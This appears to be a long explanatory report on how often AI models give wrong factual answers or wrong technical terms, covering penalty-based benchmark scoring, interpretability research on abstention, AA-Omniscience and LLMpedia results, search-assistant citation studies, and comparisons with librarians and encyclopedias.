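Exam boards have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as the SAT once did in the United States and India's engineering entrance exam has done. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring models the same way, with a penalty that depends on how confident the model should be before it answers.

Call the required confidence t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then earns on average

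p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is the better choice when this value is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So to get the highest score, a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, a whole point worse than "I don't know". (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2; the *Nature* version has 3.)

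| Required confidence, t | Penalty for an error | Average score of a 50% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 |

The formula also works in reverse, giving the confidence an answer needs when we know how much harm an error does. If the right term saves the inspector 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 60, the penalty is 6, and the assistant should answer only if it is more than 6/7 (about 86%) sure.

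Some factual tests, such as AA-Omniscience, already deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state its scoring rule, which they call an open rubric, because the right penalty depends on the situation and a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't stated. They want the main tests to include such rules, since developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

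To see what difference an open rubric makes, they put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. They then added a simple precaution: each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading this made all four models look worse. Gemini's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, even though it made fewer errors. When the question stated the penalty, the precaution raised every model's score at all four penalties in the table. (At a penalty of zero, where abstaining is pointless, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

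Telling a model the rule was not enough. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found a similar partial effect. Their prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. It also asked the model to state its confidence and listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of questions, many about obscure subjects, and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. It held back 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and gave 81% of those that were right. But if the model had answered only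 when it was more than 70% likely to be right, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong.

### What researchers found inside the models

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if something in it distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports such a signal in small versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many components that are easier to interpret. Some components were active almost only when a prompt contained a name the model could recall facts about, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Others were active almost only when it contained an unfamiliar name, such as the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

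They could also change the answers by strengthening these components. When they strengthened the unfamiliar-name component, the smallest Gemma model declined to answer almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the familiar-name component made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A circuit that leads to "I don't have enough information" is normally on, and a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, switches it off. The made-up name "Michael Batkin" leaves it on, so Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, Claude said that Batkin plays chess.

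When a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, the name may switch off the model's default refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between recognizing a name and knowing about the person. He gave four sizes of the Polish model Bielik the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, and asked who each person was. Even the smallest model's internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. But under strict grading, which required five correct answers out of five, the models got only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the famous athletes right, from the smallest model to the largest. A typical error was to identify the footballer Robert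 Lewandowski correctly and then credit him with a world championship he never won. Strict grading also failed some answers only because they were cut off, and under a more lenient standard the models got 6, 16, 24 and 33 right.

The Bielik models also almost never used the signal. In 2,520 answers, mostly about obscure or invented athletes, they declined to answer twice and hedged once.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at why such signals have so little effect. Just before each of ten open models began its reply, they compared the scores of the most likely token to start an answer and the most likely token to start an abstention. On questions that had no answer, or none in the text provided, the answer token still scored higher 27% of the time, ranging from 11% to 41% by model. Parts of the network that favor answering act in earlier layers, while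 those that favor abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A small program trained on the activity of these parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own scores did, which shows that some of the needed information was present but unused.

These models were all fairly small, and AI companies don't publish the internals of their best ones. But current commercial models also mistake unfamiliar names for familiar ones. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14–20% of the invented names used as a control.

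An assistant may answer confidently even when it has almost no information about the subject. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared a model's internal state for real and fictional people. It found traces of the concept of radioactivity for Marie Curie, but only fragments of the name for the fictional people. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identified neurons in the open model Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one particular name. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model lost most of its access to facts associated with that name but kept writing fluently.

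An assistant can also answer wrongly when its model does hold the right answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes errors in which the right answer could be read from the model's middle layers but received too little support at the end. Abstaining would avoid such errors, but a better way of retrieving the fact would be more useful.

### Why rare terms and recent changes suffer most

Studies summarized in *On the Tip of the Tongue* find that a model's accuracy depends strongly on how popular a subject is and how much training text covers it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that models' confidence is especially unreliable on questions about rare subjects.

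A reverse lookup may be particularly risky. The researchers studied names of people, places and works, not door parts, but the same mechanism would apply if familiar words in a question can stop the model from declining to answer. Double doors, gaps and metal strips are all common in training text, so a question about them looks like one the model can answer, even if the term itself appeared only a few times.

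A new name in a question can act as a warning that the model lacks recent information. Ferrando and colleagues tried the titles of 283 songs released after their models' training data ended, and the unfamiliar-name components were active more often on these. There is no such warning when a fact changes but the name stays in use. If a standards body renamed the astragal next month, a question using the old term would still look familiar to the model because that term was in its training data.

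Developers can train a model further on new facts, but *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that this can disturb the model's attention to the name in the question, and that the resulting errors spread to questions with similar wording. Late in the training, mixing in some facts the model already knew reduced the damage.

### Objections to the grading account

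Many errors come from the model repeating something false that it read, rather than from guessing, as Kalai and colleagues accept. They assume error-free training text to show that a model would make errors even then, and they expect real text to produce more. Later training has reduced some copied errors, such as common misconceptions. But penalizing low-confidence answers would do little about a false term that many pages repeat, since the model might be highly confident in it.

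No computer can answer some questions, such as what an encrypted message says when the key is unknown. According to the preprint, "I don't know" is a valid answer to those too, so computational limits explain why a model can't be right but not why it makes something up. Difficulty counting letters was a different kind of limit, which better models have largely overcome. In an example from the preprint, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out a word one letter at a time and counts correctly.

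Kalai and colleagues dispute others' claim that hallucinations are inevitable, saying this is true only of well-calibrated pretrained models. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use to someone looking up a door part. OpenAI's post adds that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

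They also don't think that more accurate models or web search alone will solve the problem. Some questions will never have an answer that can be found, and when a search turns up nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

It is harder to say whether better grading would be enough. The four models' negative scores show that they didn't adjust properly to a stated penalty, but they hadn't been trained under such rules, and training might help. Users also rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. The *Nature* paper concedes that this makes ordinary questions closer to real use, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess". The person asking about the door strip would not think to add that a wrong term would lose them six times what a right one would save, so the assistant would have to judge the stakes from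 the conversation.

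## How often are its factual answers right?

The error rate depends heavily on what people ask. In autumn 2026, a leading model answering a set of hard questions from memory got about a quarter of its answers wrong. Yet when a smaller, older model wrote an encyclopedia from memory, Wikipedia contradicted only about 1% of the claims researchers checked against it. One reason for the gap is that the smaller model selected its own topics and could leave out facts it hadn't learned.

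### Hard questions, answered from memory

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of what models know without searching. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has one short answer, usually a name, a number or a date, that only an expert should know. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the program narrowed it to a 2020 decision of the Privy Council. The team also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough.

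The model must answer without tools or documents. It is told to give only the answer and that, if it doesn't know, "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer." A second model then grades the reply. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A reply of 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right because it is not precise enough, 28.0 is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

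If c is the number of right answers, p the number partly right, i the number wrong and a the number of abstentions, the three main results are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. People often misread it as the chance that a given answer is wrong.

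In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly and had a net score of about −10.

Scores rose quickly after that. By June 2026 the record was 40, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the latest gain mainly to higher accuracy. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, and most models score lower on the new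 version. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. These scores predate the November releases of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the questions have become harder, the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates how much the models improved in a year.

### What a hallucination rate of 70% means

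Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in the version 1.1 results, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. On the remaining 10%, it abstained or was partly right. About 24% of its complete answers were therefore wrong (22 out of every 90). Its hallucination rate is higher, at 69%, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it didn't get right (22 out of every 32).

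More detailed figures for the same model on the original test agree with this. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That rate applies only to the 32.8% of questions it didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions, or roughly a quarter of those it attempted.

The table below uses the same arithmetic for other models. The first three rows come from the original test and the last two from version 1.1. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and leave out partly right answers.

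| Model | Right, % of all questions | Wrong, % of all questions | Hallucination rate, % | Net score | Wrong, % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26 | −6 | 58 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49 | 5 | 46 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81 | −10 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 69 | 46 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 11 | 54 | 7 |

Someone who chose a model by its hallucination rate would prefer Claude 4.5 Haiku to Fable 5.1, although more than half of Haiku's answers were wrong. Haiku's rate is low because it often abstained, and a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%. In an earlier version of the results, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that would be a poor choice for looking up facts.

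The rate can also rise while the answers stay about as reliable. It rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, but accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. As a result, the share of all questions answered wrongly increased only from 22.0% to 23.8%, and the net score stayed level.

The difference between the last two rows matters more to users. Gemini 4 Carbon answered somewhat fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but abstained much more often, so only about 7% of its answers were wrong. An inspector who will put the answer straight into a report is better off with Carbon, even though it leaves more than a third of hard questions without a full answer. Someone trying to remember a word might prefer Fable, since they would recognize the right word and lose little by seeing a wrong one.

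AI companies also publish their own hallucination rates, which can be compared with Artificial Analysis's only if the questions and formula are the same. The published rates can also change quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. Early copies gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, but by 5:20 that afternoon it was 2%, while the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. Users can't learn much from a 2% rate unless they know what it is a percentage of.

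### An encyclopedia written from memory

A fixed list of questions covers only what its designers thought to ask. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) instead had a model choose its own subjects. They asked GPT-5-mini to write an encyclopedia article on Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led American wartime research, and to mark names that might deserve their own articles. Software removed duplicates and generic words such as "engineer", and the model wrote articles on the remaining names, marking more names in the process. It produced 1,008,947 articles this way without using search.

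Saeed and Razniewski then drew 1,000 of the articles at random. A second model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten factual claims from each and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. The software looked up that article by the subject's name alone, so the rest of the generated text couldn't affect which evidence it found. Wikipedia covered 567 of the 1,000 subjects. For those, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and left 30.5% unverifiable.

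Here "unverifiable" means only that the Wikipedia article neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. An encyclopedia article leaves out most of what is true about its subject. If GPT-5-mini wrote that an engineer's second patent was for a valve, and the article didn't mention patents, the claim would be unverifiable whether or not it was true.

*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper, gives a real example. The model had written an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six undecided. When the checker used a selection of reputable websites instead, it found support for five of those six.

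The share of GPT-5-mini's claims that were false is therefore between about 1.2%, if all the unverifiable claims were true, and 31.6%, if they were all false. If the unverifiable claims were false as often as the ones the checker could decide, the share would be about 1.7%. The true share is probably higher, because details missing from Wikipedia are likely to be rare in training text too, and models make more errors on rare facts.

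Wikipedia supported 94.0% of claims about subjects one link from Vannevar Bush, the starting point, and 56.0% of claims about subjects six links away. The refuted share never rose above 2%, while the unverifiable share grew from 4% to 43%. Saeed and Razniewski take this to mean that the model knows things about obscure subjects that the available evidence can't confirm. But the same figures would appear if the model invented more details where Wikipedia had little information. In their companion paper, they acknowledge that these claims could be either rare knowledge or plausible hallucination, and that the evidence can't show which.

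The checker also made mistakes. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, and counted only 24 refuted claims instead of 33, so the checker seems to have labeled too many claims false. Its "supported" and "unverifiable" labels were more reliable, and the reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of them.

The 1.2% is so much lower than the error rates in AA-Omniscience partly because the tasks differ. A model writing about coal coke can describe how people make it and never mention its heating value, but a model asked for the heating value must either give an answer or decline to. LLMpedia's figures are therefore better evidence about the facts an assistant adds without being asked, as in the freelancer's profile, than about its answers to direct questions.

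The model did better on well-known subjects. When Saeed and Razniewski had it write about 1,000 or so of the most heavily edited subjects on Wikipedia, Wikipedia supported 86.0% of its claims and refuted 0.8%. For Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from xAI, the figures were 79.1% and 1.8%. Grokipedia's wording is much closer to Wikipedia's than the model's is, probably because the software that writes it draws on retrieved pages, but access to those pages evidently didn't make its articles more accurate. Its articles are more than three times as long as the model's, which may have affected the comparison.

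### Assistants that can search

Many people use an assistant that can search the web. It is harder to test than a model alone because the pages it finds change from day to day, and its answers may change too. To deal with this, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact repeated its questions in the tests for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Its staff questioned leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

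Full Fact used five criteria. Factuality means the claims are accurate, and timeliness means they are current. Transparency includes citing good sources and admitting uncertainty. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and to different wordings of the question. Civic responsibility includes balance on democratic questions and not spreading misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive topics. A common fault was presenting outdated information as current. Several models also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer can still be correct for most people who ask. On prescriptions, for example, "you pay a fixed charge for each item" is correct in England but wrong in the other three nations, where prescriptions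 are free.

Twenty-two questions are too few to yield a general error rate, and Full Fact chose them for their public importance. But asking them daily reveals errors that a single round of testing would miss. If an assistant answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, a tester who asks only on Monday will miss the error.

An earlier article reports less favorable results. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and several models responded with misinformation, even after Full Fact had published corrections. Publishing a correction therefore did not ensure that an assistant would find and use it. One would expect assistants to do badly on questions about such new falsehoods.

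The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR reported that month that 14% of the answers collected in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%, so 14% is a poor estimate of the error rate for most of the chatbots.

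Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This objection is reasonable, since a developer interface can lack instructions and tools that the public product has, but it is less convincing because the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

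Voting rules are hard to get right because they vary by state and change between elections, and old pages stay online. Even a small error can keep someone from voting, since a voter who is told the wrong deadline may find out only after it has passed.

### Do the cited pages support the answer?

An answer with links may contain statements that none of the linked pages support, or link a statement to a page that doesn't support it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) measured both problems in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, a test of four early products that included Bing Chat and Perplexity. Human judges found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of individual citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

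Later products did better but still made many such errors. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which software compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from answers to 800 medical questions. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the software's results mostly agreed with them.

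The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a broader test of news questions in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problems were with sourcing, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, and affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. In one answer, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other three.

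All three tests predate the models of 2026, and the percentages may well be lower now. The tests also measured different things, so the drop from about half of sentences being unsupported to about 30% of statements is only a rough sign of progress.

A claim may be true even if its cited source doesn't support it, because the assistant may have learned the fact in training and then attached the most relevant page it could find. An assistant can also faithfully summarize a page that is wrong. Citation accuracy therefore mainly measures how easily a user can check an answer. If the assistant correctly gives "astragal" as the term but links to a page that never uses the word, a user who opens the link can't confirm the answer there.

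### From test questions to everyday ones

AA-Omniscience does not show that a quarter of an assistant's everyday answers are wrong, because its designers picked questions that models find difficult and removed those that had become too easy. A test on which every model scored 99% would be useless for comparing them, even if its questions were a fair sample of what people ask. "What is a multiplexer", which one student asked, would have been too easy to include.

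A small share of hard questions can account for most of an assistant's errors. Suppose that 90 of every 100 lookups are easy and the assistant gets 1% of those wrong, while the other 10 are as hard as the questions in AA-Omniscience and it gets 24% of those wrong. It then makes an average of 3.3 errors per 100 answers, and 2.4 of them come from the hard questions. (The split between easy and hard is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.) In the earlier example, where an error wastes an hour and a check takes a minute, checking saves time when the error rate is above 1.7%. By that standard, only the hard answers are worth checking, although going by the overall average of 3.3% would mean checking everything.

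The grading is also stricter than most users would be. Jackson and colleagues tell the grading model to mark "1.5" wrong when the correct version number of a piece of software is "1.5.0". A hedged reply can also lose credit. In one of their examples, a model replies that it doesn't know who devised a well-known thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply counts as not attempted, although the answer is Ginet and a user could have found out which name was right with one quick search.

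Other differences, by contrast, make wrong answers more likely in everyday use than in the test. Models taking the test are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Few users think to say this, and assistants guess more readily without that instruction. The test questions are also clear and complete, while users' questions can be vague or rest on a false assumption. Experts may ask harder questions than beginners, because people ask about what they don't already know. A door fitter has no need to ask about astragals, for example, and will ask about something rarer.

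For these reasons, no published test measures the everyday error rate. It is probably well below 24% for a leading model that answers from memory, but finding out how far below would require checking its answers to a random sample of real questions.

Even a reliable average would be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right, because performance varies by subject. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. The smaller Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Accuracy tended to rise with model size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall, so a larger model isn't necessarily better at declining questions it can't answer correctly.

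Accuracy also depends on the language of the question. All of AA-Omniscience's questions are in English, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. *Better to Ask in English* (Jin et al., 2024) found that older models answered health questions less accurately in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English. Current models are much better in all these languages, but there is still far less training text in most languages than in English. An answer about the name of a door part in Finnish therefore relies on less text than the same answer in English.

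The part of the world a subject belongs to has a similar effect. When Saeed and Razniewski had three models write about chosen topics, the open model Llama-3.3-70B did worst on Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, where 35.1% of its claims were unverifiable. Wikipedia also covers this topic less well than the others they tried, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the model and how much is due to gaps in the evidence. Almost none of these tests covered what things are called, so accuracy on definitions and technical terms is a separate question.

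### How accurate were librarians and encyclopedias?

Researchers tested library reference staff in much the same way long before AI assistants existed. From the late 1960s onward, they had people visit or telephone libraries with factual questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The staff didn't know they were being tested. In 1986 Peter Hernon and Charles McClure summed up the results in *Library Journal* as the "55 percent rule", meaning that reference staff answered only about 55% of such questions correctly.

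Librarians disputed the rule for years, and their objections also apply to tests of assistants, so a model's 68% accuracy may not mean it is better than a librarian. Andrew Hubbertz argued in 2005 that such a score depends on how hard the chosen questions are. Designers tend to leave out questions that every library would answer or that none would, so scores fall somewhere in the middle. Such a test can show that one library does better than another, but not how good reference service is in general. AA-Omniscience has the same limitation.

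Critics also pointed out that short factual questions are only part of what a reference desk handles. In 2002 John Richardson reported a study in which experts judged that librarians had, in more than 90% of cases, recommended an accurate source or a sound way of searching. The two figures are compatible because they measure different services. A librarian who doesn't know the name of the door strip can give the visitor a builder's dictionary to check, while an assistant that answers from memory offers only its answer.

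The journal *Nature* published the best-known comparison of encyclopedias' accuracy in December 2005. Its journalists sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without saying which was which, and got back 42 usable reviews. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misunderstandings of important concepts. They also found 162 smaller factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in Britannica, about three per article.

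Britannica published a long rebuttal in March 2006 and asked *Nature* to retract the article. It complained that the journalists had sent reviewers extracts instead of whole articles, sometimes combined passages from different articles, and taken some texts from other Britannica publications, such as a yearbook. It also said that many of the supposed errors were not errors, and that *Nature* had not checked the reviewers' claims. *Nature* refused to retract the article and replied that any mistakes by reviewers would have affected both encyclopedias equally, since the reviewers didn't know which they were reading. That answers the charge of bias, but it doesn't show that the count of three or four errors per article was correct.

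These counts can't be compared directly with LLMpedia's. *Nature*'s experts read everything they were sent, counted omissions, and drew on their own knowledge of the subject, while GPT-4.1-nano checked at most ten claims per article and could refute only what Wikipedia contradicted. It refuted 1.2% of the claims, or about one for every eight or nine articles. That seems far better than Britannica's three errors per article, but an expert reading GPT-5-mini's articles would probably find many more faults, and might also confirm many of the claims that couldn't be settled from Wikipedia.

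## Can it be relied on for the correct term?

The correct term for a thing can depend on who is asking, unlike a fact such as the date of a court ruling. A standard may prescribe one term while the people who work with the thing use another, and the public may have its own word. Names also differ between countries. An assistant can therefore give a term that is correct in one setting and wrong in another.

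Terminologists, who compile specialist vocabularies, deal with this by tying each term to a setting. *Large language models for terminology work* (Heinisch, 2025) describes terminology as specific to a field, bound to a system such as one country's universities, and dependent on context. By that account, "astragal" is correct for the strip on a double door when the reader sells door hardware, but a joiner in Scotland might use the word for part of a window.

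### One drug, two correct names

The usual name for a drug that doctors use to treat severe allergic reactions is epinephrine in the United States and adrenaline in Britain. Its recommended international name is epinephrine. The *British National Formulary*, British prescribers' reference book, generally follows the international names. For this drug it printed "adrenaline/epinephrine" from the early 2000s, then switched to "adrenaline" alone in May 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Press' *Adrenaline/epinephrine and noradrenaline/norepinephrine name change to adrenaline and noradrenaline* (2026). Australian labels use "adrenaline (epinephrine)". *Changes to medicine labels and information leaflets*, guidance from Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, notes that differing names can confuse travelers and health professionals who trained abroad.

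Suppose a nurse in Leeds is writing instructions for an emergency kit and asks an assistant for the correct name of the drug. "Epinephrine" is defensible because it is the international standard, but Britain's national reference book no longer uses it, and a colleague searching the kit in a hurry will probably look for "adrenaline". If the assistant gives only "epinephrine", the nurse has no reason to ask whether Britain uses another name. "Adrenaline in Britain, epinephrine in the United States" would be only a few words longer and right in both places. The British change is also so recent that a model trained on older text may give both names together as current British style.

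Common use can conflict with a standard too. In 2000 the US Court of International Trade had to decide whether some imported fasteners were bolts or screws. The importer argued from general dictionaries that they were bolts. The customs service relied on an American engineering standard, which describes a screw as something people can tighten by turning its head, and the court classified the fasteners as screws. An assistant that learned mostly from general text might well have called them bolts.

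### From a description to a word

Researchers usually test reverse lookup by giving a model a definition without the word it defines and checking whether the model supplies that word. The 2024 paper *On the Tip of the Tongue* by Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 open models this way, using descriptions of 1,854 objects. Each prompt gave some example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and a word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected word or a listed synonym.

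Accuracy rose noticeably with three examples and leveled off at about 12 to 24. It fell by 25.2% on average when the researchers gave no examples and just asked in ordinary language. These models had been trained only to continue text, so they needed examples to identify the task, though current assistants generally don't. On 200 descriptions people had written for an earlier study, the model LLaMA2-13B got 74% right, compared with 43% for an older system trained specifically for the task.

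Xu and colleagues also looked at what makes a word easier to find, using all 117,659 words in the lexical database WordNet. Accuracy correlated only weakly with how common the word is (0.14), the length of the description (0.12) and the number of senses the word has (0.08), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models did slightly better with common words and long descriptions, but they still missed many common words and found many rare ones.

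*GuessBench* (2025) reports a much stronger link between a word's frequency and the model's accuracy. GPT-4o had to name what players had built in the video game Minecraft from pictures, and the correlation was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on how the researchers grouped the words. But they averaged accuracy within each group before calculating the correlation. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual words, so it produces a much higher figure even if frequency matters no more than in the other study. Common words are easier on average, but a word's frequency is a poor guide to whether the model will find it.

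*GEAR* (Almeman and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) got better results by combining a model with a dictionary. GPT-4o-mini proposed several words for each description. A second program converted each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists, and picked the dictionary entries closest to the average. The top answer was right for 89–93% of the 200 human descriptions, depending on the prompt, compared with 33% for OneLook, a popular reverse dictionary. GEAR was right for only 65–70% of 500 definitions taken from dictionaries, probably because the 200 human descriptions are all of fairly common words.

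These tests count some sensible answers as errors because of how they are scored. In the dictionaries that Almeman and Espinosa-Anke used, the accepted answers for "a type of shotgun" are "12 gauge" and "greener". A model that answered "pump-action" would score nothing, although the answer is sensible. Dorkin and Sirts (2024) therefore also accept the synonyms listed in the dictionary, an average of 3.85 per word, in *Sõnajaht*, a reverse dictionary for Estonian.

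Their system compares the user's description with definitions in an Estonian dictionary and lists the words whose definitions are most similar. The first suitable word was typically at the top of the list when the description was in Estonian and second when it was in another language. But for an English description of recommending something, the system ranked the Estonian word for "to respect" first and the one for "to recommend" 76th. However, because it selects words from the dictionary instead of generating them, it could never answer "leaf batten".

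Models sometimes fail to retrieve facts they have learned, and the same may happen with words. *Before the Word* looked for such cases in three small models, using 200 everyday nouns. The models had to name each object from a description and, in a separate test, choose the right description from four options when given the name. They could pick out the descriptions of some objects they had failed to name. In all three models, the internal activity after reading a description contained some information about the missing name, though follow-up checks found this signal weak in places. If larger models behave similarly, asking "Could it be an astragal?" might succeed where "What is it called?" fails, but the user would have to think of the word first.

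These tests are easier than many real reverse lookups in one respect, because the descriptions were written by people who knew the word. The person in the warehouse might say "metal bit between the doors" and leave out the detail that matters. The tests also cover few technical terms. Almeman and Espinosa-Anke warn that the usual test sets, drawn mostly from WordNet and the *Oxford Dictionary*, may not represent rare, changing or technical vocabulary. When they tried other dictionaries, searching by meaning alone was generally far worse than asking a language model, but it was competitive in highly technical dictionaries. For a specialist term, a good searchable glossary may therefore be a reasonable alternative to an assistant.

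### Specialist terms and other languages

A translator who needs the French for "mineral assemblage" knows the concept but not the word, much like someone doing a reverse lookup. Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek 80 English terms from the earth and environmental sciences and 80 from language technology, each with a sentence that used it. The models had to give a main French equivalent and could add secondary and rare ones. "Correct" meant the term used in the profession, and a professional translator checked every answer against terminology databases and collections of specialist texts. A model got full credit for putting the usual French term first, part credit for listing it lower down, and none for leaving it out.

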